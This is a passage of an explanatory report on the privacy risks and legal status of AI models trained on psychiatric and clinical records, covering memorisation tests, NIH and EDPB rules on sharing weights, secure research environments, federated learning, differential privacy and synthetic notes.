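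Patients with rare histories are at more risk because fewer other records resemble theirs, and because an attacker who extracts an unusual detail can more easily tell whose it is. Tonekaboni and colleagues tested this by entering a patient's age and a diagnosis that appeared only once in the training data. They found two worrying cases, one involving a mild manic episode. But a manic episode is strong evidence of a psychiatric disorder, so that prediction may have come from inference rather than memorisation. They found no memorised cases among patients over 85, another small group.

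Training a model to produce only a diagnosis or risk score may not stop it from leaking personal details either. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) studies details that appeared in a model's training inputs but not in the answers it was trained to give, and describes their exposure as a neglected risk.

None of these experiments used therapy transcripts or recordings from phones and wearables. Transcripts are detailed, which suggests a high risk, but they may repeat less standard text than hospital notes do. Most of the tests assumed the attacker could only enter prompts and read the outputs or their probabilities, but someone who downloads the weights can examine the model directly or train it further. Li and colleagues did not try to find the most a determined attacker could extract, so their figures are not an upper limit.

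The Illinois clinic that wants to fine-tune a language model on ten years of psychiatric notes would be closer to Ronaghi's experiment than to Stibbe's, because it has relatively few patients, many notes on each, and a lot of copied text. It should not take reassurance from the low figures for models of hospital codes. Before letting anyone outside use the model, the clinic should keep some patients out of the training data, attack the model using the details in an appointment reminder, and compare the results for the two groups patient by patient.

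## May a model trained on restricted records be published or sold?

Suppose the Illinois clinic runs privacy attacks on its own model and finds no trace of any patient. A university then asks for a copy of the weights, and a company offers to buy them. The clinic's answer depends on whether the law and its contracts treat the weights as data, as something derived from data, or as something new.

If a model's weights are data, they amount to a compressed copy of the notes, and every restriction on the notes also applies to the weights. If they are derived from data, a contract can restrict them even when nobody could recover any of the notes from them. If they are something new, like a textbook a psychiatrist writes after thirty years of seeing patients, the clinic can publish or sell them freely.

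It is unclear under HIPAA whether model weights that have memorised an identifiable note are protected health information. NIH and PhysioNet treat weights as derived from data, while European regulators consider what data someone could extract from them.

### NIH's pause on sharing generative models

Researchers who use genomic data from NIH's controlled-access repositories agree not to share the data, or any "Data Derivatives", with anyone outside their approved request without NIH's written approval. NIH began counting generative AI models and their weights as derivatives with a March 2025 notice, *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications*.

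An approved user may still train a generative model if NIH has approved that use of the data. She may share the model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and she may not keep it after the project closes, although she can apply to renew the project. She also may not enter the data into a public AI tool.

NIH reasons that sharing or keeping such a model "may risk disclosing" the data and therefore breaks the promise not to pass them on. The rule applies even if a developer shows that her model leaks no data.

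The notice covers controlled-access "genomic or associated data". Associated data are facts about participants that accompany their genomes, and can include psychiatric diagnoses and answers to mood questionnaires. If a study of bipolar disorder deposits 5,000 genomes along with each participant's age at their first manic episode, the notice covers both. The notice would probably also cover a generative model trained only on the episode histories, because they came from the same controlled-access collection.

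Most of the mental-health data that AI researchers use falls outside the notice because it doesn't come from NIH's genomic collections. Examples include MIMIC, GLOBEM, StudentSADD, a hospital's own psychiatric notes and a company's therapy transcripts. The notice also mentions only generative models, so it may not cover a classifier that outputs only a depression score, even if the training data came with genomes, although classifiers can memorise details too. A researcher in that position should ask NIH before sharing the weights, since the agreement's ban on passing on derivatives still applies.

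NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) described the restriction as a temporary pause. The consultation ran from 30 May to 16 July. NIH was worried that generative models might memorise and leak their training data. It asked how serious that risk is, which privacy technologies reduce it, and what else might help, and said it intended to issue guidance on keeping and sharing models. It does not appear to have issued that guidance by December 2026, when the pause had lasted 20 months.

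NIH has meanwhile widened a related set of terms for developers who build tools or maintain databases with its data; researchers apply separately. *Update to Standard Language for Developer Terms of Access* (2026) bars developers from ever selling data derivatives and requires them to destroy those derivatives when they close out their access. Since April 2026, these terms have also applied to NIH repositories that the genomic policy doesn't cover. The update doesn't mention AI models, and its examples of derivatives are genetic. But if NIH counts generative models as derivatives, as it did in March 2025, a developer who trains such a model on psychiatric interviews from one of these repositories will have to destroy it when closing out access.

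### When a model counts as anonymous in Europe

Europe's national privacy regulators coordinate through the European Data Protection Board (EDPB). In September 2024 the Irish regulator asked the Board whether a model trained on personal data is always free of personal data. The Board concluded that December, in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), that such a model is not always free of it.

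A model cannot be anonymous if its purpose is to supply information about people in the training data. The EDPB's examples include a model that imitates a particular person's voice. Regulators have to judge every other model case by case. Such a model is anonymous if there is only an insignificant chance that someone could extract personal data from its weights or obtain it by querying the model, even by accident. In assessing that chance, regulators consider all the means that people are reasonably likely to use, as they do for any data under the GDPR.

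The EDPB applies this test to "any data subject", so a low average risk isn't enough. Ronaghi and colleagues' model would plainly fail, because it copied text from patients' notes when the researchers entered the details in an appointment reminder. The model of hospital codes that Stibbe and colleagues tested would be much more likely to pass, since it barely retained even the labels they planted. But a developer would still have to consider the few patients whose risk could be well above the average.

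Whether a model counts as anonymous can also depend on who has access to it. The EDPB accepts that regulators may reach different conclusions about a model that only a hospital's employees can use and one that anyone can download, because the public includes more people with more ways of attacking it. A model that is anonymous inside the hospital might therefore become personal data when it is published.

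Nine months after the opinion, the Court of Justice held in the SRB judgment that whether coded data are personal depends on what the recipient can do with them. A company that receives a model's weights but has no patient records to use as prompts could now argue that the weights aren't personal data in its hands. That argument doesn't work well for a public release, because the weights would also reach the abusive husband who has his wife's appointment email.

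A developer who claims that a model is anonymous needs evidence. The EDPB wants regulators to check, among other things, whether the developer has kept records of:

- where the training data came from and what the developer did to reduce the personal data in them
- the privacy protections used in training, and the thinking behind them
- the amount of training data compared with the number of weights, since a model with far more weights than data has more room to memorise
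- who attacked the model, when and how, and what they found
- the advice of the organisation's data protection officer, if it has one
- what the developer told later users about the remaining risk

Passing a test shows only that the model resists the attacks in that test. If the regulator finds the developer's documentation unconvincing, it can conclude that the developer has broken the GDPR's duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a patient's data from the model.

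This approach gives developers a reason to test their models. NIH's rule does not, because it treats all generative models alike, whether or not they leak training data. But NIH's rule is much easier to follow. A postgraduate can tell at once whether her model is a generative model trained on controlled-access genomes, while competent regulators could disagree about what counts as an insignificant risk.

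The opinion is guidance for regulators and does not cover Article 9 of the GDPR, which bans processing health data unless an exception applies. A developer with psychiatric notes must therefore first find an exception that applies. The EDPB does cite a Court of Justice ruling that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them when it collects them, the ban covers the whole set even if only one item is sensitive, unless an exception applies.

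### Buying a model that someone trained unlawfully

Suppose an Italian developer trains a depression model on a clinic's notes without a valid legal basis, then sells it to a French company. The Italian regulator can fine the developer or order it to erase the unlawful part of the dataset. If erasing only that part isn't possible, the regulator can order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model, provided the order is proportionate. The FTC has required similar deletions in settlements. The EDPB says regulators may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

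The company in Lyon has its own duties if someone could still recover patients' data from the model. Before using it, the company should check where the training data came from, whether they were leaked, and whether a court or regulator has found a violation. The greater the risk to the people in the training data, the more thorough the check has to be. A buyer that skips this check will find it hard to show that its own use is lawful.

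If the Milan developer made the model truly anonymous before selling it, the GDPR doesn't apply to running it, and the EDPB considers that the unlawful training should not affect the buyer. One objection is that the developer still makes money from notes it had no right to use, and that anonymising the model before the sale doesn't benefit the patients. Regulators can still punish the developer for the training, which answers part of the objection. It is less clear whether an order to erase the model could apply to the copy in Lyon.

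### How research groups release clinical models

Since 2024, PhysioNet has asked users to treat models derived from MIMIC as sensitive. Under its current, firmer instructions for contributors, a model's licence and access level "cannot be less restrictive than the source allows", so a model trained on MIMIC is released under the same agreement as MIMIC. PhysioNet fully reviews most machine-learning projects only after they appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference. Developers must also describe the training data and procedure, and supply the weights in a file format that can't run hidden code on the user's computer.

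Me-LLaMA, a medical language model trained partly on MIMIC notes, follows this route. Its page on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, directs users to PhysioNet, where credentialed users can get the weights (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2024, *Me-LLaMA*). Kweon, Kim and colleagues (2024, *Asclepius-R*) released a language model built on MIMIC-III discharge summaries in the same way. Li and colleagues got Me-LLaMA to reproduce text from MIMIC-III notes, which supports PhysioNet's reason for restricting it.

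Other developers post model weights publicly. *MIMIC Sepsis CQL*, an experimental model related to sepsis treatment, is on Hugging Face for "reproducibility and academic inspection", and its developer warns against using it on patients. The developer trained it on MIMIC-IV but withheld the raw records and an intermediate dataset made from them because access to MIMIC is restricted.

Under PhysioNet's guidelines, the sepsis model's weights should also be posted on PhysioNet. It is less clear whether posting them elsewhere breaks the contract, because the PhysioNet licence forbids users to share access to "restricted data" but doesn't mention models. If the model can reproduce a patient's note, sharing its weights arguably gives access to that note. Sharing weights that only encode which treatments tended to precede recovery probably doesn't give access to restricted data. A court might also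 be reluctant to read the guidelines into a contract that never mentions them, but PhysioNet could still end the user's access.

A group can also publish its code without deciding what to do about the weights. The repository for *ETHOS-ARES*, a system that estimates a hospital patient's risk of death, intensive care or a long stay, contains the code for the system and for all the experiments in the accompanying paper. Anyone with access to MIMIC-IV can use this code to train a similar model. PhysioNet's agreement requires researchers to share their code in any case, and the code needn't contain any patients' details.

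Some models are kept inside the secure environment where they were trained. NHS England did this with the national version of Foresight to protect patients' privacy, and has not published the weights. Outside researchers can read about the model but can't test it.

### From a paper to a product

A published model is still hard to turn into a product, mainly because the people who supplied the data allowed only research. MIMIC is for scientific research, StudentSADD may not be used for any commercial purpose, and only people at non-profit organisations can apply for Tesserae. PhysioNet offers measurements of children's voices from the Bridge2AI-Voice project for non-commercial research only (PhysioNet, *Latest News*, 2026).

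The university team in the earlier example has 400 students' written answers under StudentSADD's terms. It further trains an open language model on MIMIC notes, then fine-tunes it on the students' answers until it can estimate from a page of writing whether the writer is depressed. The team publishes a paper with the model's accuracy and puts its code online.

To release the model's weights, the team would have to satisfy both PhysioNet and Worcester Polytechnic Institute, which owns the StudentSADD data. PhysioNet would consider distributing the model to credentialed users once the paper has passed peer review. But a model that can repeat a student's answer might break StudentSADD's ban on sharing any part of the database. The team should first test whether attacks can extract students' answers from the model, then ask the institute for written permission.

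A start-up now offers to buy the model and sell it to university counselling services. The team could argue that it would be selling what the model learned, not the students' answers, and that neither licence mentions model weights. A judge might accept that argument, but selling a model trained on both sets of records looks like a breach of the team's promises to both custodians. Even if the argument is sound, few investors would invest in a company whose only product depends on it.

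The start-up could ask the custodians for commercial terms. Worcester Polytechnic Institute might agree for a fee, if the students' consent forms allow it. PhysioNet's rules give it less freedom to agree, because anything derived from MIMIC stays under MIMIC's agreement.

It would be safer to collect new data. The start-up might pay 3,000 students to write answers and fill in a questionnaire, with a consent form saying that a company will use their responses to build and sell a screening tool. It can use everything the paper reports about which questions work best, and the team's published code if the licence allows commercial use. But it has to start with the original open language model, because a model made by further training the team's weights would still be derived from the restricted records.

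Regulators will then ask about the training data. In draft guidance of January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration recommended that makers of AI medical devices explain how they collected their data and which patients the data represent. The EU's AI Act requires makers of high-risk systems, which would probably include a depression detector sold as a medical device, to document where the training data came from and why they were originally collected. Changes to the Act in 2026 gave makers more time to comply. Makers must also sign a declaration that the system complies with EU data protection law. The EDPB notes that regulators may take this declaration into account but need not accept it as proof.

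The start-up can answer these questions because it owns its data, but data use agreements can make them impossible for other teams to answer. Some agreements require researchers to destroy the data when the project ends, and NIH requires approved users to give up a generative model as well. If a regulator later asks how many people in the training data were over 60, or whether the test patients were also in the training set, the team may have nothing left to check.

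The product that reaches a counselling service has the same design as the model in the paper, but different weights and training data. The reviewers checked the accuracy of only the paper's model, so the start-up has to test its own on new students. A counselling service should ask for those results instead of the paper.

### What restricting the weights costs

Nobody can take back weights after a public release, and anyone who downloads them can attack them for years, using methods that researchers haven't invented yet. This is a good reason for caution about releasing any model trained on psychiatric notes, even notes without names.

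Restricting the weights also makes a model harder to check. If a paper reports that a depression detector is right 86% of the time, other researchers need the model to test that figure, or to find out whether the detector misses depression in students who write in a second language. Only people with access to the data can retrain the model from the published code, and the result will be similar but not identical.

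An agreement like PhysioNet's preserves much of this checking, because approved outsiders can download Me-LLaMA and try to make it fail. But fewer people can take part, and they have to wait. PhysioNet warned in June 2026 that staffing changes would cause significant delays in approving applicants. To comply with the Justice Department's rule on bulk data, it also blocks users in China, Russia and four other countries from certain datasets, regardless of how good they are at finding a model's mistakes. A patients' group or a journalist would probably struggle to get approval.

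NIH's requirement to give up a model at the end of a project does the most damage to replication. Once every approved user has deleted the model, nobody can test the paper's claims again. The requirement does prevent copies from being left on old computers, where they are easy to lose track of, as UK Biobank discovered with its downloaded records. But NIH could also prevent this by having researchers deposit the finished model in the repository that already controls access to the data. AMIA (2026), an American health informatics association, asked for something similar when it urged NIH to support reproducible AI development within controlled-access environments.

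Models also differ too much in risk for a single rule to suit them all. A model trained on hospital codes could reasonably be released openly if tests show that it does not recall planted labels. A language model trained on thousands of therapy notes should be available only under an agreement, even if it passes its tests, because those tests cover only the attacks that someone thought of. Custodians could ask for the test results before choosing an access level, although this would take more work than applying MIMIC's terms to everything derived from MIMIC.

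However, looser privacy rules would not open every model to inspection. The start-up's 3,000 students agreed to commercial use of their data, so no data use agreement prevents the company from publishing its depression detector's weights. It will almost certainly keep them secret anyway, because a competitor could copy them. Outsiders will then be able to test the detector only through whatever access the company chooses to sell.

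## Which technical safeguards let restricted data be used, and at what cost?

A custodian that won't release psychiatric notes may still let researchers use them. It can give researchers access inside a secure environment, or send a model from hospital to hospital without moving the notes. It can also add noise during training to limit how much any one patient affects the model, or release artificial notes. All four methods reduce the risk of disclosing a patient's details, but none supplies a missing consent or legal basis. For example, university researchers trained the Foresight model inside NHS England's secure environment, but doctors still objected that GPs had supplied the records for research on Covid-19.

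### Working inside a secure research environment

Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on a hospital's psychiatric notes to predict which patients will relapse. She describes the project in an application, and a committee decides whether its purpose justifies the data she wants. If the committee approves, she takes a training course and signs an agreement. Staff then put the de-identified notes she needs in a workspace on the custodian's computers. She can read and analyse them there but can't download them, and the system logs what she does.

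*Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026) adds two privacy restrictions. Users can't bring in outside data without permission, so a researcher couldn't simply upload a voter list and match it to the notes. The operator also decides how much computing power each user gets.

When the researcher asks to export her results, the files go to an *airlock*, where staff review them before release. Many environments follow the Five Safes, a framework that covers projects, people, settings, data and outputs. According to *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025), the framework requires staff to check the risk of each output independently. Tables are fairly easy to check. If one cell shows that two teenagers on a named ward take lithium, staff return the table and ask her to combine that cell with others.

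This arrangement solves the main problem with data use agreements, which is that a custodian can't see what happens to a downloaded copy. It works only if someone checks the exports, which nobody did on UK Biobank's platform. Inoue (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, concludes that audit logs must be tied to institutions that answer for what their researchers do after getting access.

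The drawbacks of working in a secure environment are mostly delay and inconvenience. Researchers wait for approval and again for each export, and they usually can't send a note to a hosted model. Bringing in a model can also be difficult. HIC, which runs a secure environment at the University of Dundee, has to show that any trained model it lets in was trained only on data HIC is allowed to host, according to its *Disclosure control of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning models*. This is hard to show for a large language model because developers rarely publish a full list of their training data.

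### Why model weights are hard to check

Staff can check a table by reading it, but the relapse model might be a file of several billion numbers. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that the environments had no mature process for checking such files and relied on manual checks that were probably inadequate. Some environments banned exporting models. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) points out that a ban stops other scientists from reproducing the results.

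That paper introduced SACRO-ML, a set of free tools that warn about risky settings before training and run attacks on the finished model. HIC now uses a similar process, in which the researcher fills in a form about her model and a technical expert with full access to the weights attacks it and reports the risk of recovering patients' data. HIC warns that requests involving models are likely to take longer, and it can refuse to release a model. Findata, the Finnish permit authority, has researchers answer 28 questions about a model before export, but only one is about whether anybody has tested it against attacks.

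The airlock is the best place to run such a test because the training records are still there. Staff can also choose a random group of patients before training begins and withhold their records from the researcher, which provides a fair comparison group.

Even so, a test with a clean result could easily have missed several exposed patients, although European regulators want the risk to be insignificant for every patient. Suppose staff test 1,000 training patients with an attack that wrongly flags one in a thousand people outside the training data. Chance alone will produce about one flag, and Brännvall and colleagues calculate that staff need at least four before the result clearly differs from chance. If the attack catches every exposed patient, four exposed patients are enough to produce four flags, but two would do so only about a quarter of the time. If the attack catches each exposed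 patient only half the time, 12 must be exposed before staff can be 95% sure of getting four flags.

DARE UK's *AI Risk Report* recommends exporting as few models as possible. Other researchers could instead apply to use the model inside the environment, as they would apply for data. This works well for checking a paper's claims but less well for a model that doctors are meant to use, because every clinic would have to send its current patients' details into the environment and get an answer back in time to act on it.

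### Open, registered, controlled and enclosed access

A secure environment is the strictest of four common ways to give people access to data. ASPE's *Governance Considerations for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (2026) compares open and controlled access, and the first and third rows of this table draw on its findings. The US health department commissioned the report, but it doesn't represent the department's official position. The other two rows cover registered and enclosed access, which the report does not assess separately.

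| Access | What a user does | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open | Downloads the data | Anyone can reuse the data and check results | Nobody knows who has the data or why |
| Registered | Gives a name and accepts terms | Quick, and leaves a record of users | Nobody reviews the purpose, and names may be false |
| Controlled | Applies, passes a review and signs an agreement | Protection can match the sensitivity of the data | Depends on users' honesty, and is harder for small institutions |
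| Enclosed | Works in a secure environment | The custodian keeps the data and can see how people use them | Slow, costly and restrictive |

ASPE proposes open access for low-risk de-identified data and controlled access for sensitive data, such as records of rare diseases. It lets each repository decide whether users may download the sensitive data or must work in a secure environment. For psychiatric notes, that decision matters more than the choice of tier, because a signed agreement can't stop a leak from a laptop. Controlled downloads are easier to justify for a dataset like GLOBEM, which contains computed features and no free text.

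### Federated learning

Suppose hospitals in Utrecht, Leuven and Aarhus want to train one relapse model together but can't send one another their notes. With *federated learning*, a central server gives each hospital a copy of the model. Each hospital trains its copy briefly on its own notes, which stay at the hospital, and sends back an *update*, the list of changes that training made to the weights. The server averages the three updates, applies the result to the model, and sends out the new version for another round. After many rounds, the model has learned from all three hospitals' notes.

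The updates can still leak information, because each hospital calculates them from its notes. In an extreme case, Leuven trains on a single note. The model stores a set of numbers for each word it knows, and training on a note that mentions lithium changes the numbers for "lithium" but not those for many words absent from the note. Someone who sees the update can therefore work out some of the words in the note. Brännvall and colleagues cite attacks in which a server reconstructed training data from updates, or inferred whose data a participant had used.

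*Secure aggregation* is a partial fix. The hospitals disguise their updates so that the server can calculate only the total. But if only two hospitals take part, each can subtract its own update from the total to find the other's. With fifty hospitals, each hospital's update is much better hidden.

The finished model is also a risk. In 2022 Sweden's data protection authority examined a plan by two healthcare providers to train a model this way. It couldn't rule out that either provider could gain access to the other's personal data by using its own records to attack the joint model. The authority limited this finding to the conditions of that project.

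Models can be trained on people's phones instead of in hospitals. FedTherapist, a research system described in 2023, is designed to train language models this way on what people say and type, so that nobody has to collect their words. In a test with data from 46 people, it predicted self-reported depression, stress, anxiety and mood, with an AUC 0.15 higher than that of models without language data. The study was small, and although this comparison shows how useful language data is, it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost by training on separate phones instead of pooling the data.

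Federated learning is most useful when a contract or a law on transfers prohibits moving the records. Each hospital still needs its own legal basis for training, and the hospitals together must decide who may have the finished model. Federated learning is also harder than pooling the data, because every site needs suitable computers and must record diagnoses in the same way. When the model makes an odd mistake, no engineer can look through all the notes to find out why.

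### Differential privacy

*Differential privacy* limits how much any one person's data can change the result. A training method has this property if, for any two datasets that differ only by one person's data,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) in S) + δ

Here D is the dataset with the person's data and D′ is the same dataset without it, or the other way round. M is the training method, which includes some randomness, and M(D) is the model it produces from D. S is any set of possible results, such as all the models that complete a particular woman's name with "takes lithium". P is the probability of getting a result in that set, and e is the constant, about 2.718.

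The values of ε (epsilon) and δ (delta) set the strength of the privacy guarantee. If both are 0, the woman's data make no difference at all, and the model can't learn anything from anyone. A larger ε allows her data to make more difference. If δ stays at 0, including her notes can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, which is about 2.7 times when ε = 1 and about 2,981 times when ε = 8.

Those factors are easier to judge as changes in what an attacker believes. Suppose an employer thinks there is a 1% chance that an applicant's record was among those an addiction clinic used to train a model. If δ is 0 and ε is 1, no analysis of the model can raise that estimate above 2.67%. If ε is 8, the limit is about 97%. A real attack may fall far short of the limit, but at ε = 8 the guarantee alone gives the applicant little reassurance.

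The other parameter, δ, is a small allowance for cases in which the first limit fails. It has to be much smaller than one divided by the number of people in the data, because a program that published the whole file of one patient picked at random from 1,000 would satisfy the definition with δ = 1/1,000 without protecting that patient's privacy.

To train a model with differential privacy, software calculates how each record would change the weights, shrinks any change above a set limit, and adds random noise to the total. It repeats this at every training step, and the privacy losses add up to a total measured by ε. Brännvall and colleagues summarise guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, that an ε of 0.1 generally gives strong protection and values below 1 are reasonable. Many real systems have used values between 1 and 20, and the upper end of that range doesn't always protect people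 meaningfully.

### One patient with many notes

Differential privacy is defined for one person's data, but programmers often apply it to one record. The difference is large in psychiatry, where one patient can have many notes. If the guarantee is ε = 1 for each note, a patient with eight notes has a guarantee of only ε = 8 for all of them together. The limit on how much their data can change the probability of any result then rises from a factor of 2.7 to a factor of 2,981. A patient with fifty notes has practically no guarantee.

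To protect the person, the software must treat all of a patient's notes as one contribution and limit their combined effect on the model. A patient with two hundred visits then influences the model little more than one with two. But the patients with the most visits are often the most seriously ill, and a relapse model needs to learn from them. The privacy guarantee also does not cover what relatives' records reveal. For example, if a patient's brother attends the same clinic, the notes on his visits may describe her.

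### What the noise costs

Adding noise does the least harm to results when there are many patients, because it can then hide each person without obscuring the patterns they share. FCAI's *How can we ensure anonymity of AI systems?* (2025) reports that larger training sets also make individuals harder to detect, but that removing the risk through size alone would take impractically large ones. Developers of medical models therefore need something like differential privacy as well.

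Some researchers add the noise to the notes rather than to the training, which gives them text they can share. Miranda, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Differentially Private De-identification of Dutch Clinical Notes*, tried this on 102 intensive care notes. Their software randomly replaced words with more or less similar ones, and they used the altered notes to train models to recognise drugs, disorders and side effects.

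With ε at 32 or below, the models were poor at telling drugs from disorders. At the strictest settings, fewer than ten of the labelled links between a drug and a disorder remained in the text, too few to train a model to spot side effects. Accuracy peaked at around ε = 512. The privacy guarantee applies word by word, so these values aren't directly comparable with those for training a model, but Miranda and colleagues accept that the theoretical protection weakens above about 10.

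Having a language model remove identifiers and then adding noise gave the best results. Only this combination kept the share of leaked identifiers below 10%. Much of the protection came from the ordinary step of finding and removing names and dates.

### Synthetic notes that contained real identifiers

A hospital could also train a model on its notes and publish new notes the model writes. In *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026) tested whether differential privacy makes such notes safe. They fine-tuned three language models on 1,304 clinical notes that already had realistic fake names and dates in place of the real ones, so the experiment exposed no actual patient.

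To produce each synthetic note, software picked out key phrases from one of the original notes and deleted any listed identifiers from them. The model then wrote a new note using the phrases. Sarkar and colleagues counted how many original notes had an identifier that reappeared in their synthetic versions. They also measured what share of the key phrases the model actually used. These are the results for the shorter of two kinds of prompt:

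| Model | Notes with a leak, ε = 1 | Notes with a leak, no privacy method | Key phrases used, ε = 1 | Key phrases used, no privacy method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 27 | 29 | 21.9% | 19.2% |
| Llama 2 (7B) | 13 | 25 | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 Large | 15 | 49 | 5.3% | 24.1% |

Differential privacy removed most of the leaks from GPT-2's synthetic notes, but the model also stopped writing about the requested topics. With Llama 3.1, it had almost no effect on leaks or on whether the model stayed on topic. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the synthetic notes don't meet HIPAA's de-identification standard.

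The mathematical guarantee still holds here. It limits how much a whole note can influence the model, but a name or an employer can reappear for other reasons. One patient worked at "Alaska Air". The key phrases included "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote that he was walking home from work at Alaska Airlines. The model needed little from his file to produce the airline's name, which was already in its training data before the fine-tuning, but the synthetic note still reveals where he works.

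That example also points to a weakness in the method. The differential privacy guarantee covered the training but not the key phrases, which were taken directly from a real patient's note after training. When the researchers stopped deleting identifiers from the phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293. They had also set δ to one divided by the number of notes, which is loose enough to permit publishing a random note.

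Differential privacy does work against the threat it was designed for. Sarkar and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers planted five secrets in a collection of Yelp reviews and repeated them up to a hundred times. A model trained without differential privacy reproduced four of the secrets, while one trained with it (ε = 4) reproduced none. A hospital that wants to publish synthetic notes should therefore train its model with differential privacy, de-identify both the training data and the finished notes, and avoid building each synthetic note from one patient's phrases.

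### When synthetic records are good enough

Synthetic records are very useful for testing whether software works. A researcher waiting for access to a secure environment can write and debug her code on synthetic notes, then run it on the real ones as soon as she gets access. A hospital can use notes containing invented names to train software that finds names, as ASPE's *Approaches to Developing Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets and Areas for Future Research* (2026) suggests. A team can also send wholly invented notes to a hosted model to check whether it follows instructions or returns answers in the right format.

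Synthetic notes mislead when used to estimate how well a model will do with patients. A generator tends to reproduce common patterns and lose rare ones, so a suicide-risk model might do well on synthetic notes but miss a patient whose crisis is unusual. If Llama writes the notes, a test on them may also favour Llama over other models because the wording suits it. ASPE lists fidelity and generalisability among the unsolved problems and finds no standard way to evaluate synthetic data. Sarkar and colleagues measured only how closely the texts resembled each other, not whether their notes were clinically useful.

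A custodian can measure how well synthetic records substitute for real ones by training one model on each, then testing both on real patients' records that were not used to train either model. If the scores are close, including for small groups of patients, the synthetic records are probably good enough for developing that kind of model, though the final test still has to use real patients' records.

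### What regulators and custodians accept

Secure environments are the most widely accepted safeguard. The European Health Data Space will require them, and many custodians already allow work inside one that they would not allow on a laptop. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board published draft guidelines on anonymisation, which accept that information may be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. Brännvall and colleagues interpret this to mean that coded records could be anonymous for a company that works on them inside a secure environment, while remaining personal data for the custodian, although the draft doesn't mention secure environments. A model taken out of the environment would still need its own assessment.

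Regulators mainly want evidence from attacks when judging whether a model is anonymous. France's data protection authority, CNIL, follows the European Data Protection Board's test for anonymous models in *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (CNIL, 2026). Under its decision chart, developers should in most cases attack a model trained on personal data to find out whether it passes.

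The legal status of differential privacy is less certain. The Board's draft guidelines don't mention it, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data protection authority that has said which values of ε are low enough. In the United States, an expert could cite a low ε when certifying that the risk of identification is "very small", since HIPAA doesn't prescribe the expert's method. But HIPAA's Safe Harbor requires removing a list of identifiers, and adding noise during training doesn't remove any of them.

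Synthetic data may also need review. *Prototype Governance Framework for a Public Repository of Artificial Intelligence Training Datasets* (Ryan, Leaphart and colleagues, 2026) proposes admitting them to a public repository only after comparison with the original records, and with a label that identifies them as synthetic. No agency has adopted this proposal.

Contracts make the least allowance for technical safeguards. PhysioNet's rule that a model can't be less restricted than the data it was trained on makes no exception for differential privacy, and neither does NIH's ban on sharing generative models trained on its genomic data. Training a model on MIMIC, which PhysioNet hosts, with ε = 1 will make it less accurate without loosening the restrictions on its release. Adding noise also doesn't change the fact that participants in the Tesserae study didn't agree to the use of their data with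 language models.

Custodians could write a standard for publishing model weights into their data use agreements. An agreement might allow a team to publish weights if it trained the model with differential privacy at a stated ε for each patient, and if an independent tester then attacked the model and reported how many exposed patients the test could have missed. Until a custodian offers such terms, a researcher should ask, before training a model, what terms it would accept.
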